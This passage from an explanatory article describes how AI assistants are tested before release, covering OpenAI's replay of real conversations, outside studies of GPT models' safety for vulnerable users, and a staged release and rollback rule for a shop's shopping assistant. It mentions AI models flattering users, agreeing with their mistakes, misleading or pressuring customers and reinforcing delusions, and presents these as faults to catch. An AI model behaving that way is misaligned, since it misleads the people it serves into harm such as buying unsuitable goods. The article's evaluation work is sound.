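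By 2026, OpenAI was also replaying real conversations before a release. It takes recent chats, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. It then searches the new replies for faults, estimates how common each will be and checks the forecast against live traffic after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested the method on GPT-5.4. For faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time. Smaller shifts are harder to forecast. The method also can't show how people would have responded to the new replies, so it could miss behaviour that grows as the user and model reinforce each other.

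OpenAI had retired GPT-4o by October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which cited a Wall Street Journal article. The company had also built another mental health test with more than 80 licensed experts. It said that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of replies, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, and researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. These outside studies are better evidence of progress than OpenAI's own scores, but they concern vulnerable users more than everyday flattery.

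### A release rule for the shopping assistant

A shop with 4,000 orders a week can't copy ChatGPT's small A/B tests, because 5 per cent of its customers place only 200 orders a week. It can use a 5 per cent group to look for serious faults and run the A/B test on half its customers. The thresholds below are starting values.

1. **Write the plan.** Before the test, the developers record the main measure, the guardrails and their margins, the end date and the person who decides. The main measure is the share of customers who say that the basket matched their request.
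2. **Run the offline tests.** The new version has to pass every test for a serious fault. It also answers 200 questions in which the customer is wrong, such as whether suede boots will survive a wet winter, and mustn't agree with the mistake more often than the old version does.
3. **Hold the expert trial.** Five people from customer service and the shoe department, none of whom built the new version, each hold 30 conversations without knowing which version they have. They write down their objections before anyone shows them user data.
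4. **Try it on 5 per cent of customers for a week.** Staff read 100 random conversations and check every payment error.
5. **Run the A/B test on half of customers for four weeks.** The shop assigns customers, not conversations, and asks a random 40 per cent of buyers in each group about their basket. It waits for the return period to end before it decides.
6. **Release in stages and keep a holdout.** The new version goes to 75 per cent of customers and then to 95 per cent. The rest keep the old one for six months.

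The guardrails are returns (with a margin of 0.6 percentage points), cancelled orders, tasks that customers take over, and false claims in a random sample of replies. Reviewers check that sample without seeing the customers' reactions. If the new version fails any guardrail, it isn't released, however much customers like it.

The harder decisions come when all the guardrails pass but customers and experts disagree:

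| Customers' answers | Experts' view | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No objection | Releases the new version |
| Better | It misleads, flatters or pressures customers | Stops the rollout and investigates |
| Better | They dislike the tone or length | Releases it, because customers can judge this themselves |
| No better | They like it | Keeps the old version, unless the new one repairs a fault that customers can't see |
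| Worse | It is more accurate or more honest | Looks for a clearer or kinder wording, then tests again |

In the second case, the experts have five working days to support their impression with examples. Their impression alone is enough to stop the rollout but not to end the project. Two reviewers then look for the suspected fault in 200 conversations from each version, without knowing which version wrote which reply. If the fault is more common in the new version, the developers fix it and start again, and the examples become a permanent test. If the reviewers find no difference, the rollout resumes and the shop monitors that fault for three months. If the reviewers can't agree, the old version stays.

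This rule gives experts more power to delay a release than customers have to speed one up. Experts can be wrong, and a cautious team could use the rule to block every change it dislikes. The time limit and the blind review reduce that risk, and the shop should also record how often the objections are right. A delay makes customers wait a few weeks for a better assistant, but releasing a flattering one could lead them to spend money on boots that leak, and their approval wouldn't reveal the mistake.

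The shop keeps the last version that passed all current tests ready to run. Any employee on duty can restore it without approval after a wrong charge, a leak of private data or a repeated order that nobody requested. The shop also restores it if a guardrail crosses its margin during the rollout, and the person named in the plan has to explain in writing any decision to try the new version again. After a rollback, staff contact affected customers, cancel the wrong orders and correct the profiles that the withdrawn version changed.
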